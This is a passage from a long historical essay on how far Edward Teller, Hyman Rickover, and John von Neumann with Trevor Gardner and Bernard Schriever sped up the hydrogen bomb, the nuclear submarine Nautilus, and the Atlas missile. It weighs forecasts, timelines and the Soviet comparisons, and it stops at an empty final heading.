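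The historians Richard Rhodes and Chuck Hansen have argued that Teller's persistence also did harm, because his fixation on the Super kept Los Alamos from looking at alternatives. Fitzpatrick replies in the conclusion of her thesis, *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, that nobody can prove Teller was the biggest obstacle, and that the charge holds only if the bomb was late. She notes that much of the talk about lost time began with the participants. In 1953 the chairman of the congressional committee asked leading scientists how much time the country had lost. Teller answered four years and five months, from September 1945 to February 1950, without mentioning that he had been away from Los Alamos for much of that time or had proposed a postponement himself. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project in 1950, also thought the country could have been four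 years further ahead. Bradbury replied that the necessary computers had not existed in 1946.

Teller's figure depends on the assumption that an earlier start would have produced the idea correspondingly earlier. An earlier start could have exposed the Super's faults sooner, but the next step required an insight that could not be scheduled. That insight came partly from research on atomic bombs, work that Teller had wanted the laboratory to give up.

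### Building the device without Teller

In September 1951 Los Alamos proposed a full-scale test for November 1952. Teller wanted the test four to six months earlier, and he wanted to direct the work. Bradbury instead chose Marshall Holloway, who, according to the Los Alamos *Staff Biographies*, had designed nuclear components for the Nagasaki bomb. Holloway was known as a good administrator and had clashed with Teller several times. Teller left the laboratory about a week after the appointment and later complained that Bradbury could not have found anyone who would slow the project more effectively.

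The device, called Mike, exploded at Enewetak in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, on the date the laboratory had set. Morgan (2026), in *The Untold Story of Building the First Megaton Thermonuclear Fusion Device*, gives its power as 10.4 megatons, about 500 times that of a 1946 atomic bomb. The whole period from Truman's first order to the test divides as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
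| From the order to the joint report | January 1950 – March 1951 | 13 |
| From the report to Teller's departure | March – September 1951 | 6 |
| From his departure to the test | September 1951 – November 1952 | 14 |

It therefore took 20 months to turn the idea into an explosion, and Teller was away from Los Alamos for about 14 of them. That is good evidence that the originator did not have to finish the job. The evidence would be stronger if he had left in March, because when he left in September he had already explained the theory in written reports, and other physicists at Los Alamos understood it well enough to carry on.

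Garwin, whom Fermi had called the best student he ever had, was one of those physicists. In a 1995 letter Garwin wrote that his role in designing Mike was central, and other evidence supports him. Chadwick names him among the five main designers, along with Carson Mark, Conrad Longmire, Marshall Rosenbluth and Teller. Teller himself praised Garwin's contribution in the same 1979 statement in which he was so grudging about Ulam. Garwin had neither proposed the original idea nor campaigned for the bomb. Turning the principle into something engineers could build took a further kind of insight, which an able newcomer with no official position or reputation could supply.

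Holloway's engineers began work in October 1951, before the theory was complete, as engineers at the wartime laboratory had done. This saved time, but they had to change the design whenever the theorists learned something new. Wheeler's group at Princeton calculated how the fuel would burn, borrowing time on machines in New York, Philadelphia and Washington. Bethe wrote that such rapid progress depended on fast computers that had not existed a year earlier. Once Los Alamos had a good design to test, any delay in the calculations would probably have delayed the whole project.

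The best argument for Bradbury's timetable came in March 1952, when the part of the design that had looked easiest turned out to have serious faults that required a major redesign. Bethe judged that this came at the last moment that still allowed a November test. Teller's timetable would have left no time for the redesign, and the test would very probably have failed. Even with the later date, Los Alamos had to fly out one modified component less than a week before the explosion. Teller was not persuaded, and in August 1952 he told the Air Force that progress since Truman's order had been slower than national security required.

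Garwin thought the work would "surely have taken longer" under Teller, because Teller kept having new ideas and pressing them so forcefully that engineers could hardly have finished anything. Bradbury went further and wrote that a rushed programme on Teller's terms could have set the field back ten years. He pointed out that the first three tests by Livermore, a new weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found, had failed under Teller's direction. But Bradbury had a strong motive to disparage a rival laboratory, and Livermore had its own director, Herbert York, so its failures are weak evidence about Teller. Garwin's opinion deserves more weight, because he had no such quarrel with Teller and knew the engineering at first hand.

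The founding of Livermore shows how effective Teller was as an advocate. Early in 1952 he briefed the secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, who reportedly stood up and said "give us this weapon and we'll rule the world". The Air Force threatened to set up a second laboratory if the Commission would not, and by the summer the Commission had agreed to one. Teller had persuaded the government to create a laboratory within months of losing an argument over who should run a project. He was a far more effective advocate than Szilard, although he could also point to a rival superpower, and the Air Force wanted what he was offering.

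### Whether the Soviet and British bombs were independent

The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike, and Britain did so in November 1957. If the Soviet scientists found the idea independently, the world would have had such a weapon by late 1955 even if nobody at Los Alamos had thought of it, and the Americans brought it forward by three years at most.

Stolen secrets cannot explain the Soviet success. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, so he could only have passed on the Super, and Bethe expected any programme that relied on it to fail in the same way. Soviet physicists were also capable of original work. In August 1953 they tested a device of about 400 kilotons that they had designed themselves, which aircraft could have carried much more easily than Mike. Most of the Soviet device's energy came from fission, and it was not a two-stage bomb.

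Hirsch and Mathews, whose article the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in December 2025, suggested another source. The Mike test scattered debris through the atmosphere, and a competent laboratory could have learned something important from it about how the bomb worked. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had worried about this before the test. Bush knew how much could be learned from debris because he had chaired the panel that reviewed the American analysis of the first Soviet atomic bomb. York thought it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come very much later without the American test. Bethe agreed that the debris had probably helped, though he said he couldn't prove it. He told Hirsch and Mathews that he would expect a country to need about three years to build a hydrogen bomb after studying the debris.

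The evidence for Britain is more direct. Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them for their opinion. If his memory is accurate, the British bomb does not show how long an independent discovery would have taken.

This evidence does not settle whether Soviet scientists arrived at their design independently. Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether Soviet scientists used the debris, and the three-year gap fits independent work just as well. Chadwick writes that the Soviet Union and Britain both reached comparable designs independently, but he mentions this only in passing and does not discuss the debris. Even if Soviet scientists did work independently, they knew once Mike had exploded that a very large hydrogen bomb was possible, which Los Alamos had not known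 in 1950.

Later programmes show that such gaps are weak evidence. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took more than eight. Bethe said he could not explain China's speed. Five countries eventually had the weapon, which counts against his 1952 view that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project took a similar course. Either the discovery depended less on chance than he thought, or the later countries had help.

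Three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much sooner the weapon arrived because of the work at Los Alamos, though it could be too low if the Soviet programme learned from Mike. That estimate is for the whole laboratory, and Teller's and Ulam's own share may be much smaller, since Garwin or somebody else there might have found the idea before the Soviet scientists did.

### If Truman had refused

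Wellerstein has asked what would have happened if Truman had not ordered the programme. Bradbury thought a refusal could have stopped only full-scale testing. Los Alamos had been studying thermonuclear reactions since the war and, in his words, "One cannot tell scientists not to think!" Ulam's contribution supports this view, because it came from work on atomic bombs that would have continued anyway. But the accelerated programme produced the 1951 test that Bethe counted among the lucky accidents, and without it Teller might have gone back to Chicago before Ulam had anything to tell him.

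A refusal would probably not have lasted beyond August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested its own device. If Truman's successor had then given the order and the work had taken the same 33 months, the first American two-stage test would have come in about May 1956, three and a half years later than it did. Better computers or progress at Los Alamos in the meantime might have shortened the wait. If the Soviet programme was independent, its bomb of November 1955 would have come first, by about six months.

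The United States would not have been defenceless in the interval. By May 1952 Los Alamos was designing an ordinary atomic bomb with a yield of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested the next year. Bethe thought a yield of one megaton was entirely feasible.

Bush urged the State Department to postpone the Mike test and first propose an agreement that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. He argued that the agreement would not need inspectors because each side would detect a violation at once. Acheson had assumed in 1950 that Soviet work would go on regardless, and the Soviet test in 1953 gives some support to that assumption. But it is weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a test ban, since the United States never offered one before Mike.

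## Hyman Rickover and the nuclear submarine: management from two offices at once

Marshall Holloway turned other people's ideas into the Mike device and finished it on the planned date. Hyman Rickover, a US Navy captain, did much the same for nuclear-powered submarines and became one of the best-known officers in the country. Other people thought of putting a reactor in a submarine and invented the type of reactor that drove the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, but Rickover usually gets the credit for sending it to sea years early. It first sailed under nuclear power on January 17, 1955.

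Navies wanted nuclear submarines because diesel engines need air. A diesel submarine could run submerged on its batteries for only a limited time before it had to surface or raise a breathing tube, which radar could detect. A reactor needs no oxygen, so a nuclear submarine can travel fast under water for weeks. In February 1960 the *Sargo* cruised under the polar ice and surfaced at the North Pole (U.S. Naval Institute, 1960).

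### Other people's ideas

Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, attended Fermi's Navy briefing on fission in March 1939. According to *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), Gunn was already thinking about a submarine, while most of the naval staff in the room had a weapon in mind. He obtained $1,500 for research, and in 1941 he recruited Philip Abelson, a young physicist who was working on a way to separate uranium isotopes.

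In March 1946 Abelson and two assistants proposed a nuclear submarine that could be running within two years. They planned to put the reactor beneath the main hull of an advanced German design, where the crew could not have reached it at sea. They described the conventional equipment in some detail but wrote almost nothing about the reactor. Their superior, Admiral Harold Bowen, wanted the Navy to run its own nuclear programme, and he could go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. But General Groves still controlled the wartime data and refused to share it freely, and Abelson's laboratory had too few people to manage without it.

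The reactor design came from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at the government's large nuclear laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1946 he suggested using ordinary water, under high pressure to stop it from boiling, both to slow the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and to carry away the heat. The hot water flows through tubes in a boiler, where it turns a separate supply of water into steam for the turbines, so the radioactivity stays in the reactor's own loop.

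The fuel needed a metal casing that would resist hot water without absorbing many neutrons. Samuel Untermyer, an engineer at Oak Ridge, suggested zirconium, which seemed to absorb too many. His colleague Herbert Pomerance then found that most of the absorption came from an impurity, hafnium. Rickover decided to use zirconium while laboratories could still make only small amounts of it at enormous cost. His technical contribution was mostly to choose early and correctly among other people's proposals.

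### Two years without authority

During the war, Rickover ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, the part of the Navy that designed and bought its vessels. In June 1946 Admiral Earle Mills, then the bureau's deputy chief, sent him with four younger officers to Oak Ridge to learn about reactors. Mills knew that many colleagues found Rickover abrasive, and did not put him in charge. Rickover got round this by persuading his Army superiors at Oak Ridge to let him write the reports on which the other officers' promotions depended. The younger men had better training in mathematics and physics, but he outworked them. He also required a written summary of every course and conference, so the group built up a detailed account of what was known about reactors.

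When the group returned in 1947, Mills split it up and gave Rickover a staff job with no authority. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3*, a profile that presents him as a neglected prophet, says his office had once been a ladies' room. Mills was interested in nuclear power but did not yet think it urgent. The new Atomic Energy Commission, which had sole legal authority over reactors, cared more about making plutonium for bombs.

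At Oak Ridge, Rickover nevertheless persuaded Harold Etherington's engineers, who were working on a civilian reactor with poor prospects, to start studying Weinberg's design instead. In Washington, he and a colleague drafted a letter for Admiral Nimitz, the head of the Navy, to send to the Secretary of the Navy, asking for a nuclear submarine. They also drafted the Secretary's orders in response. Rickover then spent weeks collecting the necessary endorsements, with help from two submariners on Nimitz's staff, and Nimitz and the Secretary signed in December 1947. A passage reprinted in Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship* calls such a paper a "Hunting License" and says that the person who wants the job done has to write it and fight for its approval.

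This licence did not bind the Commission. In January 1948 Mills proposed a single office that would act for both agencies, but the Commission's staff rejected it in March. Mills was losing patience, and in April he gave a speech, drafted by Rickover, telling an audience that included most of the commissioners that less than 1% of the design work had been done. He put Rickover in charge of the Navy's side in July, and a new nuclear power branch followed in August. After the Commission again refused to let industry start on a submarine reactor, Rickover drafted a protest threatening that the Navy would go ahead alone, and won the Secretary's support within two days. A mediator then arranged a compromise, and in December Westinghouse signed a contract to build the reactor. Early in 1949 the Commission set up a reactor division, and Rickover became head of its naval branch while keeping his Navy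 post.

### Using both offices

Hewlett and Duncan write that Rickover could write a letter for his superior at the Commission to sign, asking the Navy to act, and then draft the Navy's approval for the chief of his bureau. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History repeats a simpler version, the well-known story that he used to send letters to himself. Both superiors still had to agree, and persuading them often took weeks. But neither agency could easily keep information from him, and if one stalled he could apply pressure through the other.

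The deadline for *Nautilus* is a good example. In August 1949 Admiral Louis Denfeld, who had succeeded Nimitz, signed a requirement that a nuclear propulsion plant be ready to install in a submarine by 1955. CSBA, a defence think tank, credits Rickover with drafting the requirement, while Hewlett and Duncan write that he and his staff helped a young officer draft it. Rickover chose to read the requirement as meaning that a complete submarine should leave the shipyard on January 1, 1955. He then drafted a memorandum for the bureau's new chief, Admiral David Clark, that set this date. The memorandum pointed out that the Commission had scheduled much of its reactor work to meet the date, and Rickover was himself in charge of that work.

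In March 1950 he briefed the Navy's General Board, which reviewed shipbuilding plans, and was careful to speak as the Commission's representative. He argued that the Navy should have a hull ready for the engine it had asked another agency to develop. The board approved the ship and restored the torpedo tubes that another board had removed, so that *Nautilus* would be a warship and not just a test vessel. Congress authorised the submarine that summer.

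### Starting the ship before the prototype worked

Engineers usually developed a new engine by building a test version with its parts spread out for easy access, then a prototype, and finally a ship. Rickover combined the first two steps. His land prototype, Mark I, stood in the Idaho desert with its machinery arranged as it would be inside a submarine. This forced the engineers to deal with weight and space from the start, and it gave the shipbuilders practice. He also began the ship, with its Mark II reactor, long before Mark I was finished. President Truman laid the keel of *Nautilus* in June 1952, and Mark I first produced useful power at the end of May 1953.

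The bureau's ship designers thought this too risky. They wanted to operate the prototype for four months, then take 12 months to prepare the contract design and 36 months to build the ship. Even if Mark I ran on schedule in May 1952, the ship would not be ready until September 1956. Mark I was about a year late, so the designers' 52 months would have ended in September 1957, some 32 months after *Nautilus* sailed. The overlap probably saved less than 32 months, because the designers later proposed a shorter timetable that kept the steps in order. It was still the largest single time saving in the programme that can be dated, but it would have been an expensive mistake if Mark I had failed.

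Rickover limited the risk by developing a second reactor in parallel, cooled by liquid sodium. General Electric built it, and it went to sea in the *Seawolf* in early 1957.

### Staff and contractors

Many government project offices left technical decisions to the companies they hired. Rickover thought the government could not judge a contractor's work unless its own staff understood the engineering, so he trained them. He helped set up a course in nuclear engineering at MIT and a reactor school at Oak Ridge, and picked most of the school's first class himself. His secretaries gave him a pink carbon copy of everything they typed, including drafts, and he returned the copies covered in criticism. In technical meetings he expected junior engineers to argue with him, and he treated silence as agreement.

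Zirconium shows what this could achieve. In 1948 the only American producer made about 86 pounds of the pure metal, at $135 to $235 a pound. Another part of the Commission was in charge of buying the metal, and Rickover thought progress was too slow. In May 1950 he won the right to deal with producers directly. In July he approved a Westinghouse plant designed to make 3,000 pounds a month, and it was running just over twelve weeks later.

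His methods also caused delays. By early 1951 much of the work on Mark I was behind schedule. That June he had engineers from his office and Westinghouse shut themselves in a room until they could talk frankly, which took ten days. They concluded that every telephone call from Washington set off an emergency at the laboratory, pulling senior engineers off their regular work. Once they had stopped defending their organisations, they quickly agreed to abandon a control-rod mechanism that had held up the design for months.

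Rickover tried the same kind of meeting with General Electric in 1952, but it failed after a few sessions. Westinghouse had created a separate division for the submarine, and its president wanted to catch up with General Electric in nuclear power. General Electric already had a large nuclear business, and its president saw Rickover as one customer among many. Rickover had the same skills and held the same two offices in both cases, so the difference must have come largely from the companies. *Seawolf* sailed about two years after *Nautilus*, although General Electric had also started about sixteen months later than Westinghouse.

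### Passed over for admiral

In 1951 a Navy selection board considered Rickover for promotion to rear admiral and chose two other engineering captains. A second board passed him over in 1952, which meant he would have to retire in 1953. So few places were available that one rejection was not suspicious in itself, but Rickover had made many enemies. He ignored naval customs, criticised equipment that was not his responsibility and rejected the bureau's way of managing projects. He was also a Jewish immigrant in an officer corps that had few Jews, and his supporters suspected prejudice.

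Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, Rickover's biographers, believed that the first rejection led him to seek protection outside the Navy, according to a review of their book in the New York Review of Books. He had already been cultivating Congress. In 1950 he had warned its atomic energy committee that the Soviet Union would probably build nuclear submarines, and had won over the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon. After the second rejection, *Time* and Congressman Sidney Yates of Chicago took up his cause. Early in 1953 the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of 39 other captains. The Secretary of the Navy then instructed the next board to choose an engineering officer with experience of nuclear propulsion, which hardly anyone else had. The board chose Rickover in July.

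The dispute probably had little effect on when *Nautilus* sailed. By the summer of 1953 Mark I was working, the hull was well advanced, and Rickover had spent five years training people who could have finished the job without him, much as Los Alamos finished Mike after Edward Teller left. The dispute had a far greater effect on the programme over the next three decades, because Rickover ran it until 1982.

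### How many years he saved

According to The New York Review of Books, the Navy's consensus in 1946 seemed to be that a workable nuclear engine might take twenty years or more. Polmar and Allen conclude that Rickover made nuclear propulsion practical far sooner than others thought possible. The forecasts that Hewlett and Duncan found in the records are mostly much more optimistic:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date |
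|---|---|---|---|
| Abelson | March 1946 | submarine running within 2 years | by 1948 |
| Admiral Cochrane, chief of the Bureau of Ships | spring 1946 | at least 4 to 5 years | 1950–51 or later |
| Rickover | November 1946 | 5 to 8 years with existing resources | late 1951 to late 1954 |
| Ernest Lawrence | summer 1947 | reactor in 3 years, if the Navy spent $100 million | 1950 |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 1948 | shipboard reactor in 10 years, combat ships in 15 | 1958 and 1963 |
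| Bureau ship designers | by spring 1950 | submarine no earlier than September 1956 | late 1956 |

*Nautilus* came eight years earlier than Oppenheimer had forecast for combat ships, but slightly later than the latest date Rickover himself had predicted. The early forecasters had not yet dealt with the engineering, and some of them assumed funding that nobody had offered. Their forecasts are weak evidence of when the ship would have sailed without Rickover, but they undermine the claim that everyone expected to wait until the 1960s.

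The Soviet programme is a better comparison. Stalin approved a nuclear submarine in September 1952, and the first, K-3, sailed under nuclear power 70 months later, in July 1958, about three and a half years after *Nautilus*. The American programme took 65 months from Denfeld's requirement to the same stage. A country without Rickover, and with less experience of reactors, therefore worked almost as fast once it began. The Soviet designers knew that the Americans were building such a ship, which may have saved them from exploring other approaches, and K-3's machinery was unreliable. Still, the similar pace suggests that much of the American lead came from starting earlier, and Rickover's lobbying in 1947 and 1948 was a large part of the reason for the early start.

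Rickover may have saved more than three and a half years, because if the Soviet leadership was reacting to *Nautilus*, a slower American programme might have delayed K-3 too. But the Bureau of Ships already wanted nuclear power and would have pursued it under somebody else. Its designers' schedule suggests a delay of up to 32 months without him, plus whatever time a less insistent officer would have lost in dealing with the Commission. Both comparisons are consistent with his having sped up the work by two to four years.

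### What the offices contributed

Rickover's career is a test of what the posts added. For nearly a year after his return to Washington, he had no authority and obtained signatures, sympathy and some studies at Oak Ridge, but no contract for a reactor. He had a contract five months after Mills put him in charge. Mills's growing anger with the Commission also helped, but the change is too large to ignore as evidence that the posts mattered.

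Other people held suitable posts and achieved much less. Captains Armand Morgan and Albert Mumma were formally responsible for nuclear matters in the bureau from January 1947 but did little to press for a reactor. Admiral Thorvald Solberg, whom the Commission expected to become the Navy's liaison officer, had drafted the compromise in March 1948 that gave up the joint office. Bowen had rank, access and determination, but he antagonised the people who controlled the data. The posts were therefore necessary but not sufficient. Rickover, like Vannevar Bush, had largely created the position he needed.

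Hewlett and Duncan went further, writing of the alliance between the agencies and companies that "he alone could make it function". They had unrestricted access to the files and insisted on reaching their own conclusions, but they worked for the Commission, and Rickover had suggested the book. Polmar and Allen are less admiring, and point out that he had influential patrons because so many other officials saw the value of nuclear power. Mills was the most important, since he appointed Rickover against the wishes of his own colleagues.

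Rickover was not the only person who could run such a project. The New York Review of Books judges Admiral William Raborn, who directed the Polaris missile submarine program, at least as brilliant a manager. Raborn had the advantage of Rickover's reactors and a government that already wanted the weapon.

Rickover certainly needed ability to master reactor engineering in his late forties, and greater intelligence might have helped him spot the faulty control-rod design sooner. It would probably have helped him less with the Commission, where he needed allies, persistence and eventually a title. Researchers would need to study many managers to learn how far good management depends on measured intelligence.

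### Reactor choice and dependence on one man

Rickover's success may have harmed civilian nuclear power. He also directed the construction of Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957 with a pressurised-water reactor. Low cost matters more in a power station than the compactness a submarine needs. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the Navy's early investment gave water-cooled reactors a lead in experience that rival designs could never make up, even if some would have been better for generating electricity.

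The charge is fairer for power stations than for submarines. Rickover tried the main alternative, sodium cooling, at sea in *Seawolf*, but the system leaked and was so hard to repair that the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor. In 1968, an accident in the liquid-metal reactor of the Soviet submarine K-27 killed nine men. On land, Britain and Canada developed other types of reactor despite the American lead, so Rickover's choice did not bind every country.

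Critics also said that too much depended on Rickover. He insisted on interviewing every officer who applied for nuclear training, and as the numbers grew the interviews became hurried and capricious. From 1962 he was past retirement age and needed a presidential waiver every two years. Even he and his staff could not define the method that Hewlett and Duncan set out to record. The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan addressed part of the problem by signing an order that made the organisation permanent, according to NR-HA's *History of Naval Reactors*. The programme has continued under later admirals, so it did not depend on Rickover as completely as his critics feared.

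His defenders point to the safety of American naval reactors, which have run for thousands of reactor-years without a known meltdown or a release of radioactivity that harmed the public. In 1961, a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight of its crew within weeks. The American record is not perfect. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men after its reactor shut down and the crew could not restart it in time, though the Navy thought a burst seawater pipe had probably started the disaster. The comparison with the Soviet fleet supports Rickover's insistence on training and inspection. It is weaker evidence that only he could have imposed them, because the record has lasted more than forty years since he left.

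## Von Neumann, Gardner and Schriever: scientific reputation and the American long-range missile

Rickover got *Nautilus* built largely through the two offices he held. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had found calculating machines for Los Alamos, helped to start the American programme for an intercontinental ballistic missile in 1953 and 1954 as an adviser, not as the missile's inventor or chief designer. Such a missile is a rocket that climbs above the atmosphere and then falls freely onto a target some 5,000 miles away. Von Neumann told Air Force officials that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for it to carry, and they believed him. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, used von Neumann's support to win money and priority for Atlas, the first American missile of this kind, and General Bernard Schriever got it built.

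### A lighter bomb and a smaller rocket

In January 1951 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Convair to study a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead. Half the missiles had to land within 1,500 feet of a target 5,000 nautical miles away (Neufeld 1990), an accuracy that no guidance system could then achieve. Schriever later estimated that the rocket would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines (Gainor 2011, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*).

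The Mike device of November 1952 weighed 82 tons, partly because it needed heavy equipment to keep its liquid fuel extremely cold. Designs with solid fuel were expected to be far lighter. In March 1953 von Neumann and Edward Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. That was about fifty times the power of the warhead first planned for Atlas.

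A more powerful warhead can also be less accurate. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead fifty times as powerful can miss by about 3.7 times as much. The 1,500 feet becomes about 5,500, a little under one nautical mile. The requirements changed as follows:

| Who set or proposed them | Date | Warhead | Permitted miss |
|---|---|---|---|
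| Air Force, in its contract with Convair | January 1951 | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 feet |
| Committee under Clark Millikan, an aeronautics professor | December 1952 | 3,000 pounds | 1 mile |
| Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at the research organisation RAND | February 1954 | 1,500 pounds | 3,000 feet |
| Committee under von Neumann | February 1954 | 1,500 pounds | 2 to 3 nautical miles |

Von Neumann's committee accepted larger misses than the cube root rule would justify for a one-megaton bomb, presumably because its members expected more powerful warheads or had whole cities in mind as targets. The Atlas that eventually flew had three engines and weighed a quarter of a million pounds.

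The warhead also had to survive falling back through the atmosphere, and pointed shapes had melted in tests. In the summer of 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aviation laboratory in California, found that a blunt nose would create a shock wave that carried much of the heat away. Hugh Dryden, who ran Allen's agency, later said this discovery and the light bomb had turned the missile from "a practical impossibility to a virtual certainty".

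### Others who reached the same conclusion

Air Force development officers were already assuming a 3,000-pound warhead in August 1952, before the Mike test. Augenstein went further, reporting that no technical obstacle now seemed likely to prevent a long-range missile, that the missile could be 40% smaller, and that it could be in service before 1960 with more money and a higher priority.

RAND published Augenstein's report on February 8, 1954, two days before von Neumann's committee delivered its own. The National Park Service describes RAND and the committee as independent organisations that reached the same conclusion. They were not completely separate, because Augenstein briefed the committee in December. He may also have known the views of von Neumann's nuclear weapons panel, which had reported to the Air Force in October. But he had finished his work in November, when the committee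 was only about a month old, so he can hardly have got his conclusions from the committee.

Soviet leaders had the same idea that autumn. They asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much a hydrogen bomb would weigh, because they wanted to put one on a missile that the rocket designer Sergei Korolev was proposing. The idea of combining the new bomb with a long-range rocket was therefore a multiple discovery and did not depend on von Neumann.

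### Gardner's choice of chairman

Gardner was 37 when he became the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development in 1953. He had worked on rockets and atomic weapons during the war and later founded an electronics company. Neufeld quotes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant, and a bastard". Senior officers were not used to taking orders from young civilians. Gardner had official authority and was very determined, but he lacked the reputation to settle a technical argument with generals.

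Schriever, still a colonel, had heard von Neumann speak in March, and in May he went to Princeton to make sure he had understood. Gardner made the same trip twelve days later, and that October he set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers, code-named Tea Pot and chaired by von Neumann. The Air Staff, the officers at Air Force headquarters, had wanted the service's own advisory board to do the review. Gardner later recalled choosing members he hoped could influence sceptical officers. Schriever's biographer, Neil Sheehan, concluded that Gardner essentially wanted eminent scientists to confirm that the missile was feasible.

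Comparing von Neumann's committee with Millikan's earlier one gives a rough idea of what von Neumann's added. In December 1952, Millikan's committee had also recommended a lighter warhead and looser accuracy requirements, but it wanted to test the components on other missiles first and thought a prototype would be ready in 1962 at the earliest. The Air Staff then approved a slow, fairly low-priority programme. Fourteen months after Millikan's committee made its recommendations, von Neumann's called for a "radical reorganization" that could put a missile in service within six to eight years. Millikan, the chemist George Kistiakowsky and Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs served on both committees. Pat Hyland, another member of von Neumann's committee, recalled that von Neumann summed up in a "masterly fashion" and persuaded the others that Atlas was the most promising of the three missiles they had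 reviewed.

More than the chairman had changed since Millikan's committee, which reported less than two months after the Mike test. By 1954 weapon designers knew more about lighter bombs, the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device of its own, and Eisenhower's appointees had replaced Truman's. The Air Force's commanders accepted Gardner's plan in March 1954, partly because they feared losing the missile to the Army. On March 1 a solid-fuelled hydrogen bomb had exploded with nearly three times its predicted power, so there was evidence for a lighter bomb besides von Neumann's forecast by March 19, when Harold Talbott, the Secretary of the Air Force, ordered work to go ahead.

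Von Neumann also feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, a subject where his mathematical ability gave him no advantage. The first draft of the report stated the danger strongly. American intelligence knew very little about Soviet missiles, so the committee settled for saying that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out", and von Neumann added a personal statement of his "grave concern". His colleagues evidently did not defer to him on everything, and they were right to insist on softer wording, because the Soviet government did not approve its own missile, the R-7, until May 20, 1954.

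### Highest national priority

The Air Force gave Atlas its top priority in May 1954, but this did not bind the rest of the government. Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, told the acting secretary of state that about 180 other Defense Department projects were also said to have "highest priority". He reported an estimate that cutting through the usual approvals could save a year or more.

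On July 28, 1955, Eisenhower and the National Security Council heard a briefing on the missile. Gainor says Gardner and Schriever had worked to obtain the briefing, and he credits it with winning the missile national priority. The minutes record only that the briefing took place, so it is impossible to tell whose argument persuaded Eisenhower. A presidential panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, had recommended the same priority in February, and two senators were urging a crash programme.

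The record of the council's meeting on September 8, when it agreed the wording of the directive, is much fuller. According to the National Security Council (1955) minutes, Vice President Richard Nixon asked von Neumann whether the draft "went far enough". Von Neumann, attending for the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested replacing "all practicable speed" with "all possible speed". The council rejected the change but adopted wording from two other members that made the missile a programme of the highest priority "above all others, except as directed by the President". Nixon said that an argument from the acting secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr., had greatly impressed him. Hoover had warned that allies would drift towards neutrality if the Soviet Union showed off such a missile first.

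The minutes also contain a small sign of von Neumann's standing. Donald Quarles, who had succeeded Talbott, suggested that scientists report to the council on any promising approaches the programme was neglecting. A little later General Nathan Twining, the Air Force's chief of staff, said he was greatly impressed with "Dr. von Neumann's idea" of such a report. Twining seems to have credited Quarles's suggestion to the most famous scientist in the room, though von Neumann may have said something similar that the minutes left out.

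Eisenhower approved the council's action with amendments. He had revised the draft three days before the meeting and had said he did not want a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Von Neumann's advice therefore probably made little difference to the final decision. His influence was greatest in 1953, when he convinced Schriever and Gardner.

### How Schriever ran the programme

Schriever took command of the new Western Development Division in Inglewood, California, on July 1, 1954. The Air Force normally made one aircraft company responsible for designing and assembling a whole weapon, and Convair expected to do this for the Atlas missile. Schriever instead made Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company that the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded, responsible for technical direction. Ramo-Wooldridge wrote the specifications and settled conflicts between the contractors, while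 Convair built the airframe and assembled the missile.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) gives two reasons for this arrangement. No single company understood all the technologies involved, and a manufacturer would naturally judge the choices by its own interests. If a missile was likely to miss, for example, engineers could improve the guidance or use a more powerful warhead, and each fix would benefit a different contractor.

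Aircraft companies objected that they were giving their know-how to a future competitor. They also had reason to be suspicious because Ramo and Wooldridge had both sat on the committee that recommended a new management body, and their company had supplied the committee's technical staff. The Air Force tried to reassure them by barring Ramo-Wooldridge from making parts for the missile without special permission.

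Schriever's division also worked on several stages of the program at once. Construction of Atlas launch facilities began in May 1957, a month before the first missile flew. For each important system, the division paid for a second version in case the first failed, and this led to a second missile, Titan. When critics called the duplication wasteful, Gardner replied that it insured against failure and saved time through competition.

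The chain of approval became shorter after the September directive. A committee that included Schriever and was led by Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official, proposed having one missile committee for the Air Force and another for the Defense Department. According to Neufeld, this cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to 10. The new procedures eliminated a two- to three-month review for new factories and a construction approval process that took at least eighteen months. The Defense Department accepted them on November 8, 1955. If the 32 authorities removed had acted one after another, each would have had to take about eleven days for their removal to save a year.

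The remaining authorities could still reject Schriever's plans. In 1956 the Air Force's missile committee, chaired by Quarles, sent back his development plan because it cost too much. Schriever eventually dropped one group of 40 Atlas missiles and reduced the 1958 budget from $1.672 billion to $1.335 billion. The Defense Department also restricted overtime. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the government began to expand the programme again.

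### How much time the three men saved

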